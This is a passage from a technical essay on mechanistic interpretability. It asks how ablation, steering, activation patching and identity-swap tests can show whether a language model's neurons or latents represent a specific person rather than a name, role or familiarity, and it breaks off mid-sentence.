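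A neuron for a bare name could pass this kind of test without representing anyone. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes autoencoder latents in GPT-2, a small early language model, that responded to particular names. The model was tested on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct continuation is "Mary". When the correct name was the one a latent responded to, ablating that latent lowered the name's log odds by 0.67 on average, which roughly halves the odds. Ablation had essentially no effect on other prompts. Mary is not a particular person in these sentences, so the selective effect must concern the name.

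### Controls that separate a person from a name

Trump was a better control than a random celebrity would have been. He succeeded Obama as president, so a neuron that tracked the office should have mattered for both men. His score stayed stable, which makes it less likely that the neuron tracks the office. It could still track the surname, Obama's family or his political party, and each of these possibilities needs its own control.

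| Test case | What it shares with Barack Obama | Recall after suppression, if the neuron tracks him |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Obama | surname, family, years in the White House | unchanged |
| Barack Obama Sr., his father | first name and surname | unchanged |
| Obama, a city in Japan | the word "Obama" | unchanged |
| Joe Biden | party, administration, later the presidency | unchanged |
| "The 44th US president" | the person, without the name | lower |

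A spouse is an especially important control. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the Barack Obama neuron in CLIP, the image model discussed earlier, also responded to Michelle Obama. In a language model, their names also share a last token, which is where the researchers took their measurements. Asking whom Michelle Obama married would require the model to recall Barack Obama, so a drop in accuracy on that question would not show that the model had confused the two. Asking where she was born would be a fairer test.

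The model must also be able to answer questions about the control person accurately before suppression. If it can't recall anything about Barack Obama Sr., the test can't show whether suppression damages that recall. Adding a short biography to the prompt could solve this, but the test would then involve reading as well as memory.

Work on unlearning, which trains a model to forget selected facts, already offers ways to choose near neighbours. *PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for making models forget a person, scores each possible neighbour by

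s = N₁ + N₂ − ΔN₃ − ΔN₄ + N₅

N₁ is 1 if the two people share an occupation, and N₂ is 1 if they share a nationality; otherwise each is 0. ΔN₃ and ΔN₄ measure how far apart the two people are in birth year and fame, and N₅ measures how similar they look in photographs. All the terms range from 0 to 1. An American politician with distances from Obama of 0.1 in birth year and 0.05 in fame, and a visual similarity of 0.6, would score 2.45 as his neighbour. A French footballer with distances of 0.3 and 0.1 and a visual similarity of 0.4 would score 0. The benchmark keeps the five highest scorers.

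*Opt-Out* (2024) instead selects ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and are linked from it, preferring widely read pages. This should often pick up spouses, rivals and successors. Neither method selects for shared names, so a researcher would have to add namesakes by hand.

### What each kind of ablation removes

The result of a suppression test depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists zero, the mean, and resample ablation, which uses the neuron's value from another input. For a question about Obama, the other input could be the same question about Trump. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers usually regard zero as more aggressive than the mean because it can disturb later components that rely on ordinary input,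 even if the ablated part was irrelevant to the task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on a common scale. They took pairs of prompts with opposite answers and expressed each inserted value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two prompts, and Δ is the second value minus the first. A dose of +1 leaves the first value unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the second. Doses between −1 and +1 insert a value between the two.

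The same arithmetic applies to two people. Suppose the Obama neuron has a value of 6 for Obama, 1 for Trump and 0.5 on average across many people. Then m = 3.5 and Δ = −5.

| Edit to the Obama prompt | Inserted value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 |
| Resample, from the Trump prompt | 1 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.4 |
| Negative, factor −1 | −6 | −3.8 |
| Negative, factor −3 | −18 | −8.6 |

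In this example, the first three edits all bring the neuron close to the value it would have if the question were about Trump, while a factor of −3 goes far beyond that. Zero ablation can also go too far when two people produce similar values. If the neuron's value for Michelle Obama were 5, the contrast would be only −1 and zero ablation would be a dose of −11, which would wipe out everything the two have in common along with the small difference between them. Ahmad and colleagues saw the same effect in their data, where mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 for pairs with little contrast. A researcher who wants to know whether a neuron distinguishes two similar people should therefore swap their values instead of setting both to zero.

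*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the component with the constant that harms the model's performance least. Any remaining harm comes from losing the component's variation between inputs, not from a poor choice of constant. But if every test prompt is about Obama, the best constant will be close to the neuron's usual value for Obama, and the ablation will remove almost nothing. Mean ablation has the same weakness, so both methods need prompts that cover many people.

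Directional ablation removes a direction from the residual stream and leaves the neurons' own values alone. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the same projection formula as the Lindqvist example. Directional ablation can have a larger effect than zeroing one neuron. Suppose the Obama neuron adds 6 units along its output direction and other parts of the network add 2 more. Zeroing the neuron removes only its 6 units, while directional ablation removes all 8. Directional ablation is the better test if the network writes the same information in several places, but it also removes anything else along that direction, including part of any feature that overlaps with it.

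### Why ablation can miss a real role

Redundancy is the most familiar reason for a false negative. Suppose two neurons both identify Obama, and either is enough for the model to name his wife. Ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both would stop the model from answering correctly. *From Correlation to Cause* gives this explanation for the modest effect of its name latents, which contributed to the right answer but were not necessary for it. For the 22 people who failed the suppression test in Qwen2.5-7B, there may also be neurons that matter but have backups.

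Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied how Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant character and four invented personas: a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog. In a preliminary check, ablating one autoencoder latent rarely changed a behaviour that they already knew was tied to it. They offer two reasons. An autoencoder often splits one feature into several latents, so the others remain active after the experimenter removes one. The model also holds the same information at more than one token, so it can recover at one position what it has lost at another.

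Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. When one component is ablated, others change their output and part of the behaviour survives. Researchers call this self-repair. In GPT-2's name task, for example, ablating the attention heads that copy the right name caused backup heads to take over.

Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that some later components always counteract an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, so ablating the signal also removes the counteraction. Suppose an Obama neuron raises the log odds of "Michelle" by 3, and a later neuron responds to that signal by lowering them by 1. Ablating the Obama neuron removes both effects, so the log odds fall by only 2, which understates the neuron's direct contribution of 3.

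To test this, they used statements that a model had to judge true or false. In each of four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this signal and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. For most of them, a straight line fitted the results:

contribution = baseline + γλ

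A negative γ means that the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This fits steady opposition, because a component that switched on only after damage should have produced a bend. The study covers one kind of question and reads the answer at a single token, so it doesn't rule out true backups for facts about people.

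Compensation could be a particular problem for entity neurons because nearly all the top ones in Qwen2.5-7B are in its first six layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The next layer opposed a layer's contribution more when they doubled it, and wrote something similar in its place when they removed it. This replacement was strongest in the early layers, so later layers might restore some of what ablating an entity neuron removes.

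The comparison is indirect because Patrawala and colleagues scaled the output of whole layers, not single neurons. They also found that a layer cancels some directions and strengthens others, so the next layer might not cancel an entity neuron's output. But their results suggest a reason, other than a wrongly chosen neuron, why some entities may have needed a high activation strength. If the next layer cancels part of every increase in a neuron's output, a small increase may have no effect.

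### Why steering can overstate one

After their null results, Danilov and colleagues tried steering instead. Adding a feature's direction can reveal its effect even when other latents carry the same information, because the test doesn't depend on removing that information. They steered each latent in both directions, at twice its highest recorded activation, and generated six groups of 12 responses per latent. A second language model judged what had changed. A latent passed if at least 10 of the 12 responses showed the effect in at least two groups.

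They then repeated the test with random directions of similar size. Of the 50 random directions at each layer, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. A consistent change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses a direction. The kind of change was more informative, because some of the selected latents made a persona offer help like an assistant or admit to being an AI, and no random direction did. Most of the random directions that passed had no coherent effect across the groups.

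Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering puts the model in a state it doesn't normally reach. The same objection applies to the activation test in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* wherever it required a high strength.

The right control can depend on the strength of the intervention. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends testing a feature at several strengths, alone and together with related features, and against random directions that disturb the model's internal state by the same amount. In three models, the feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while random directions of matched size did not. A random direction can therefore be too weak a control, because a real feature may do more damage for reasons unrelated to its supposed meaning.

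Another person's neuron is a fairer control because the network has learned to respond to it, so the wrong-neuron result of 1.8% is the strongest evidence in the entity-cell study that the activated neurons carry specific information. A stronger test would use the neuron of someone easily mistaken for the target. If Michelle Obama's neuron also led the model to answer questions about X as though X were Barack Obama, the two neurons would be carrying something the couple share.

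## Activation patching with values the model itself produces

If steering works only far beyond a feature's natural range (the values it takes on unedited inputs), it doesn't show that later layers respond to values within that range. Activation patching is a stricter test because it copies a value from a run on a real input. We can also use the model's unedited behaviour on that source input to predict how far the answer should move, whereas with steering we can predict only the direction.

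Copying also makes the test more specific. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can reveal components that respond differently to the two politicians. It does not change a component that represents only that the answer is a country, because that component has the same value in both runs. Zeroing would disrupt both kinds of component.

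However, copying in a value does not make the whole internal state natural. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, a steered state is almost surely one that no prompt can produce. Possible prompts form a countable set, so the states they produce leave gaps everywhere in a continuous space. The same reasoning applies to very small edits, and probably to most patches, because the copied value is placed among values from a different input. Patching still has the advantage of keeping the feature's own value within its natural range.

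### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that researchers often run together.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between two kinds of input | The difference holds on new inputs |
| Control | Editing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering, with the value reached compared with the natural range |
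| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values reproduce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | Removal or rescue |

The tests for sufficiency and use start from a pair of inputs. The target input c₁ produces the behaviour, and the comparison input c₀ produces less of it. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the feature has the value z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two unedited runs:

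Δ = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

**Installation** copies the target's value into the comparison run. Its score is the fraction of the natural contrast that this reproduces.

ρ_install = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

**Removal** copies the comparison's value into the target run. Its score is the fraction of the contrast that this eliminates.

ρ_remove = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

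In **rescue**, the experimenter edits an earlier part of the network in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour, then restores the feature's natural value while leaving the edit in place. The score is the fraction of the edit's effect on the behaviour that the restoration reverses.

ρ_rescue = average of [Y_R − Y_U] / average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

A score of 1 means a complete effect and 0 means none. Zhao points out that scores can fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot or push the model the wrong way.

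In an invented example with the two women called Maria Silva, an assistant reads an email thread and answers the question "Can Maria Silva approve this invoice?" Maria Silva is the founder of the practice in the target thread and the bookkeeper in the comparison thread. The measured behaviour is the log odds of "yes" against "no".

| Run | Feature's value | Log odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper thread, unedited | 1 | −2 |
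| Founder thread, unedited | 8 | 3 |
| Bookkeeper thread, founder's value installed | 8 | 1 |
| Founder thread, founder's value removed | 1 | 2 |
| Founder thread, earlier layer edited | 2 | 0 |
| Same edit, feature restored | 8 | 1.5 |

The natural contrast is 3 − (−2) = 5. The installation score is (1 + 2) / 5 = 0.6, the removal score is (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2, and the rescue score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The two threads share a name but differ in the woman's role, so a feature that tracks the role of founder could give the same results.

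Che and Li call the installation score the sufficiency strength. The use strength is the larger of the removal and rescue scores, here 0.5. They take the larger because either test alone can miss a real role, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If either of two parts is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), installing one part produces it but removing one does nothing. If the answer needs both parts (an AND gate), removing one prevents it but installing one does nothing.

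Rescue can reveal a redundant part that removal misses. If the earlier edit disturbs both copies of the information, restoring one may be enough to recover the answer. Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because of redundancy. Rescue addresses the same problem without pushing the feature past its natural range.

By these definitions, the activation test in the entity-cell study comes close to installation only at a strength of 1, and success at much higher strengths shows only control.

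### Latents for known and unknown entities

Che and Li applied these tests to two latents from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined how a model represents whether it can recall facts about something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete facts about each. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

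They then recorded sparse-autoencoder latents at the last token of each name and gave each latent a separation score:

s = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

To find a latent for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for films could not rank first. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

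The winning known-entity latent responds to LeBron James, San Francisco and the film *12 Angry Men*. The unknown-entity latent responds to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "20 Angry Men". These latents therefore track familiarity, and neither could be a feature for one person. The unknown-entity latent also responds to "Michael Joordan", although a reader would probably recognise this as a misspelling of the basketball player Michael Jordan's name.

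Ferrando and colleagues used ordinary web text to test a simpler explanation, that the latents respond to how predictable a name's tokens are. In the smaller Gemma model, the correlation between a latent's activity and the token's predicted probability was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and zero for the unknown-entity latent. They also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%.

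For the steering test, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity latent's direction made the model decline nearly all of them, and also made it decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Steering with the known-entity latent led it to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown.

The added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream state. One of their examples shows how erratic the effects of such edits can be. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unedited model answered Berlin. At a strength of 400, the edited model replied that it had found no information about him. At 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its answer began with a stray word fragment.

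Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, and the model declined far fewer questions. This is better evidence that the direction matters when the model runs normally, because the test doesn't depend on adding a very large vector. But the test removes the direction at every token and layer, so it doesn't show what the latent's value at the name contributes.

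### The latents inside their natural range

Che and Li's October 2026 audit first replicated the original associations on 800 held-out entities. The known-entity latent ranked a known entity above an unknown one 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity latent ranked an unknown entity above a known one 75% of the time. Chance is 50% for both.

The control result also held. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention from 33% to 79%. A response counted as an abstention if it gave no substantive answer because the model expressed uncertainty, declined, claimed inability or rejected the premise. A second language model classified the responses. The original study's method, which searched for stock phrases, would have put the steered rate at 92%.

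A latent can track a property of the input without controlling the model's response to it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied another latent in the same Gemma model that was active on 88% of invented entities and on no real ones. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer.

The audit's central test compared a natural value of the unknown-entity latent with an extreme one. On 400 further questions, Che and Li set the latent to these values at the last token of the name. The natural value was near the 95th percentile of the latent's ordinary values, and the extreme value was the one that the published steering reaches.

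| Unknown-entity latent | Value | Questions with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 148 of 400 (37.0%) |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 154 of 400 (38.5%) |
| High target | 117.8 | 196 of 400 (49.0%) |

The natural target raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The high target raised it by 12 points, far less than the 46 points from full steering, probably because the published method also edits every token after the name. However, the two experiments used different samples of questions.

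A weak result could mean that no natural value of any feature changes behaviour at a single token. Che and Li ruled this out with a direction fitted to prompts that instruct the model either to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its average value on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

They then ran installation and removal on 148 pairs of known and unknown entities, matched by question type. The unedited model abstained on 45 known entities and 86 unknown ones, a natural contrast of 27.7 percentage points. Installation reproduced 12% of this contrast for the unknown-entity latent and 5% for the known-entity latent. Removal eliminated 7% of it for the unknown-entity latent and 20% for the known-entity latent.

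All four intervals included zero, but they extended up to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent. The results therefore count against either latent carrying most of the contrast, but each could still carry a moderate share. Che and Li did not run rescue on these latents, so the latents' use strengths could be higher than their removal scores.

The size of the edits helps explain the gap between steering and installation. On average, the unknown-entity latent was 4.6 units higher for the unknown entity in a pair than for the known one. Moving the state one unit along the latent's direction raises the latent's value by only about 0.28, so an average installation moves the state by 4.6 / 0.28 ≈ 16 units, while the published steering moves it by 400.

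### The same entity under a rare alias

In those 148 pairs, the two prompts name different entities, so they may differ in more than familiarity. Che and Li's alias test keeps the entity the same and changes only its name. One pair consists of the questions "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?", which refer to the same video game. Across 500 pairs, the model was more accurate and the known-entity latent had a higher value when the prompt used the common name.

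Che and Li tested whether the latent carried this advantage. They ran the rare-alias prompt again and copied in the latent's value from the common-name prompt. In a separate run, they copied the whole residual-stream state from the same layer and token.

| Change to the rare-alias prompt | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Use the common name | +11.2 | 7.6 to 14.8 |
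| Copy the whole state | +10.6 | 7.2 to 14.0 |
| Copy only the latent's value | −0.2 | −2.0 to 1.6 |

Copying the whole state recovered nearly all of the advantage, so the missing information was available at that layer and token. This makes the null result for the latent much more informative. Even the top of the latent's interval, 1.6 points, is only about a seventh of the gain.

This experiment is the closest in the audit to a test of identity. A version for one person could copy a candidate feature's value from a prompt that says "Maria Silva" into one that calls her "Mia". If the feature tracks her and the model uses it to recall facts about her, accuracy on the "Mia" prompt should move towards accuracy on the full-name prompt. Copying the whole state would again show how much improvement is possible. Copying the value from a prompt about the bookkeeper should not help.

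The success of the whole-state copy doesn't show that the state carried the entity's identity. The word "genre" comes before the name, so the model may already have begun to retrieve the genre by the last token of the name. The copy might then transfer part of the answer. A stronger test would insert the state from one question into a different question about the same entity.

In a related test, *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced one entity with another in a question, such as the software SLIB with JDeveloper, and recorded how the internal state changed halfway through the model. They then added that change to a different question about SLIB and compared the effect with that of replacing the name there. With plain-text prompts, the transferred change predicted the effect of the real replacement better than assuming no change did,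 with 45% less error in a small Qwen model and 49% less in a small Llama model. The reduction was only 22% in Gemma 2 2B, but it rose to at least 58% once they restored the marker that normally opens Gemma's input.

Most of what transferred in the small models was a general push towards one answer. JDeveloper's developer is Oracle and its programming language is Java. Let δ₁ be the change in the log odds of "Oracle" against "Java" when the question asks for the developer. Let δ₂ be the change in the log odds of "Java" against "Oracle" when it asks for the language. Chen and colleagues split the two changes as follows:

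selective part = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

shared part = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

Suppose the replacement favours "Oracle" by 4 in the developer question and by 1 in the language question. Then δ₁ = 4 and δ₂ = −1, so the selective part is 1.5 and the shared part is 2.5. The shared part favours "Oracle" whichever question is asked. In the small Llama model, the transferred change removed nearly half the overall error but increased the error in the selective part by about 11%.

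A patch from a prompt about Obama could similarly make "Michelle" more likely even when the question asks for his birthplace. An experimenter who asked only about his wife would mistake this for successful recall. Each patch therefore needs to be tested on several questions with different answers. Chen and colleagues also added to both questions the same change, which favoured neither. It reduced the selective error more than random changes did, so the later layers adapt a change to the question to some extent.

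### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

The latents might have failed because a sparse autoencoder divides familiarity up badly, not because familiarity plays no part. To check this, Che and Li computed a direction by subtracting the model's average state on known entities from its average state on unknown ones. They did this at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3.1 8B, and tested both directions at the last token of the name.

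| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

In Llama, installing the value for unknown entities raised abstention on known ones from 120 to 280 of 400 questions, close to the 299 for unknown entities. Removing that value from the unknown entities lowered abstention only from 299 to 287. Installation alone would wrongly suggest that the direction was central to the behaviour, and removal alone would wrongly suggest that it hardly mattered. In Gemma, installation would make the direction seem unimportant and removal would make it seem central.

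Gemma's scores fit an AND gate. Removal has a large effect, while installation and rescue have small ones, as they would if the behaviour also needed something that the edits did not supply. Llama's first two scores look like an OR gate, with a backup that takes over after removal. But a simple backup doesn't explain the weak rescue. If the earlier edit had disabled both the direction and its backup, restoring the direction should have repaired most of the damage. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for the edits, which would make removal and rescue both understate what the directions contribute.

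### How the value gets into the model

One feature set in the audit scored highly on all three tests. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) had linked 147 latents in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The nurse is" and "The nurses are". Che and Li treated these latents as one feature spread over six layers. Because the original test sentences reused nouns from the training sentences, they wrote 232 new pairs with new nouns. The feature scored 0.95 on installation, 0.95 on removal and 0.88 on rescue.

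These scores depend on how the experimenter writes the values into the residual stream. The usual method, the decoder update, moves the state along each latent's decoder direction by the difference between the desired and current values. Because the directions overlap, the latents' new values differ slightly from the desired ones. Che and Li therefore tried an encoder-constrained update, which searches for a change to the state that makes the new values match almost exactly. The match was far closer, but installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56, while removal stayed high at 0.98.

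The toy example of the violinist Clara Lindqvist, where the candidate direction was v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), shows how this can happen. Adding v to the state raises the reading along v by 1 and the log odds of "violin" by 1.4. Adding (1, 0.5, 2) also raises the reading by 1, but raises the log odds by only 0.5 because its third entry favours "piano". Two edits that produce the same reading can have different effects because later layers respond to the whole state, not just its component along v.

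The result also depends on which tokens are tested. Removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Similarly, a test at a single mention of Maria Silva could miss information that the model also stores at her job title or at a later "she".

Che and Li therefore treat a high score as evidence only about a particular feature at particular layers and tokens, with one way of writing the value and one measure of behaviour. A high score does not guarantee that the experimenter has found the model's usual mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes patches that succeed through a normally dormant pathway. A low score weakens the claim under test, but the feature could still have other causal roles.

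They also acknowledge that a natural value can still produce an unnatural state. In the invented invoice example, the founder's value of 8 is installed in a state that otherwise comes from a thread about the bookkeeper. Each part occurs in ordinary use, but the model may never have processed the two together.

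## Identity-swap tests and people known only from context

In the invoice example, the founder's value changed the answer in the bookkeeper's thread, but the two threads differed in both who the woman was and what her role was. An identity swap separates these factors. The experimenter either changes the person while keeping the name, role and order of mention the same, or changes one of those while keeping the person the same, and then patches the candidate feature between the two runs.

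### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose the assistant's stored notes describe both Maria Silvas and add that the architect may approve invoices even if her job or surname changes. The right answer then depends only on which Maria Silva sent the message. Each prompt ends with a message and the question "Can the sender approve this invoice?", and the test again measures the log odds of "yes" against "no". The test has four steps.

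1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one factor. To change only the person, let both women sign as Maria Silva, write as treasurer of the same trade association and come second in the notes.
2. Run both prompts unedited. If the model can't tell the women apart here, a patch has nothing to explain.
3. Record the feature's value in one run, the source, and copy it into the other, the recipient, at the same layer and the matching token.
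4. Compare the change in log odds with the change that each rival explanation predicts.

The text still has to give the model some clue to who is writing, such as a mention of the sender's own drawings or ledgers, so swapping the person also changes the clue. The experimenter should vary the clue from pair to pair, because otherwise a feature that tracks drawings could pass the test.

Six swaps cover the rivals introduced earlier. Where a row does not mention role or order, both runs share them.

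| Swap | Source run | Recipient run |
|---|---|---|
| Person | principal, signing as Maria Silva | bookkeeper, signing as Maria Silva |
| Name | principal, signing as Maria Reis | principal, signing as Maria Silva |
| Role | principal, after stepping down as director | principal, as director |
| Order | principal, second in the notes | principal, first in the notes |
| Person against name | principal, signing as Maria Reis | bookkeeper, signing as Maria Silva |
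| Person within a profession | principal, unsigned | another Portuguese architect who writes as often, unsigned |

Suppose the unedited log odds are 3 for the principal and −2 for anyone else, a natural contrast of 5. Suppose also that copying the feature changes the log odds by 3 if the thing it tracks differs between the two runs, and by 0 if it doesn't. For the bundle, let a change in any one trait (name, city, profession or writing style) count for 1. Finally, assume that everyone in these swaps is equally familiar to the model under either surname. These assumptions give the following invented predictions.

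| What the feature tracks | Person | Name | Role | Order | Person against name | Person within a profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal herself | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| The name "Maria Silva" | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| The role of director | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese architects | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Familiar people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whoever the text names first | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
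| A bundle of the principal's traits | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |

Three columns separate the person from the name. In the person column, a feature for the principal changes the answer and a feature for the name doesn't, while in the name column the reverse is true. The "person against name" column is the most useful because the two explanations predict changes in opposite directions. Even a noisy measurement is enough to distinguish +3 from −3, whereas a small positive effect in the person column might come from a weak person feature or from a bundle.

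A feature that does nothing would score 0 in the name, role and order columns, just as a perfect person feature would, so those zeros are evidence for a person feature only if the same feature also produces the predicted +3s. The installation score is undefined in these columns because the right answer is the same in both runs, which makes the natural contrast, the formula's denominator, zero. The experimenter has to report the raw change in log odds instead.

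Tests that use only the two Maria Silvas cannot distinguish a feature for the principal from a feature for Portuguese architects. The two features give the same results in every column except the last, and the test in that column requires a third woman.

### Facts that should stay put

A patch can also produce the predicted answer by damaging the model. If the edited model said "yes" to every question, it would pass the person swap, so the experimenter also needs a second set of questions whose answers the patch should not change.

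Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around this check. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. In one example, the experimenter copies a candidate feature for "continent" from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia, but it should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark gives each feature three scores:

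Cause = share of answers about the target attribute that change to the source's value

Iso = share of answers about the other attributes that keep the recipient's value

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

An edit that did nothing would have a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 1, so its Disentangle score would be about 0.5. The published averages look modest compared with that. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, on entities not used to find the features, the best method averaged 0.60, sparse autoencoders averaged 0.49, and copying the whole state averaged 0.41.

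The best method searches for a small set of directions by training directly on patches, with rewards for changing the target attribute and for leaving the others unchanged. Its Cause scores for Nobel laureates vary widely.

| Attribute | New laureates | Laureates used in training, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 78% | 73% |
| Field of the prize | 58% | 72% |
| Country of birth | 28% | 73% |
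| Year of the award | 4% | 27% |
| Year of birth | 2% | 12% |

The patch works best for attributes that many laureates share and worst for those that come closest to identifying a single laureate. Part of the gap is probably due to the number of possible answers, since the data contain four values for gender and 145 for birth year. The drop for country of birth is harder to dismiss, and suggests that some of what the method learned was specific to the people in its training data.

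These difficulties persist. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses the benchmark and notes that a single internal state often entangles a city's language with its country, continent and time zone.

An identity test differs from an attribute test in which answers should change. Patching a feature for a person should change the model's answers about every fact specific to the sender, including her birthplace, her phone number and what she may approve, rather than about a single attribute. It should leave answers about the invoice total and the name of the site manager unchanged. Suppose a patch switches 7 of 10 answers about the sender to the principal's and leaves 18 of 20 other answers unchanged. Cause is then 0.7, Iso is 0.9 and their average is 0.8. If only the answer about approval changed, the feature would more likely represent a permission than a person.

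The facts that a swap should leave unchanged must not follow from the facts it should change. Huang and colleagues found that none of their supervised methods could change a city's country without also affecting its language. Asking whether the sender owns the practice would be a poor control for the same reason.

### How a model links facts to a stranger

Nobel laureates appear in a model's training data, but most principals don't, so the model has to bind facts to them as it processes the conversation and the stored notes that the software adds to the prompt.

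Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city Bob lived in. They proposed that the model marks each person and the matching fact with a shared tag, the binding ID:

state at the name = vector for the name + ID vector for pair k

state at the fact = vector for the fact + ID vector for pair k

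Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. The ID vectors at names and at facts differ numerically, but the model matches them. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the fact whose ID matches Bob's.

To test this, they averaged the internal states over 500 samples with varying names and countries, which left the difference between the first pair's ID and the second's. They added that difference to one state and subtracted it from the other, which swapped the two IDs without changing the names or countries. The accuracies below are for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and count an answer as correct if it agrees with the original text.

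| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing because the second exchange undid the first. If the edits had merely damaged the model, making two of them would have made things worse. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

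In this scheme, the two Maria Silvas' names contribute the same vector, so the binding ID may be the main thing that keeps their facts apart, along with any description the model has already attached to each name. But the ID carries no information about either woman, and the same ID can mark any person or object. Feng and Steinhardt took ID vectors from a task about coloured shapes and used them in a three-person version of the capitals task. The model got 71% right, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors and 33% by chance.

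The mechanism is widespread but not universal. The same researchers found a question-answering task in which the model bound facts in another way.

### Order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, later found that much of what distinguishes one slot from the next is its order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of boxes and their contents, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. They found a direction along which the model's internal state for a box shifted with the box's place in the list. When they moved the state for Box Z one step along this direction, the model tended to answer that Box Z contained the stone. When they moved it further, the model tended to answer with the map. The results were similar when the lists described people selling or carrying objects.

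Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, looked instead at the model's state just after it has read the question. The proposed description is

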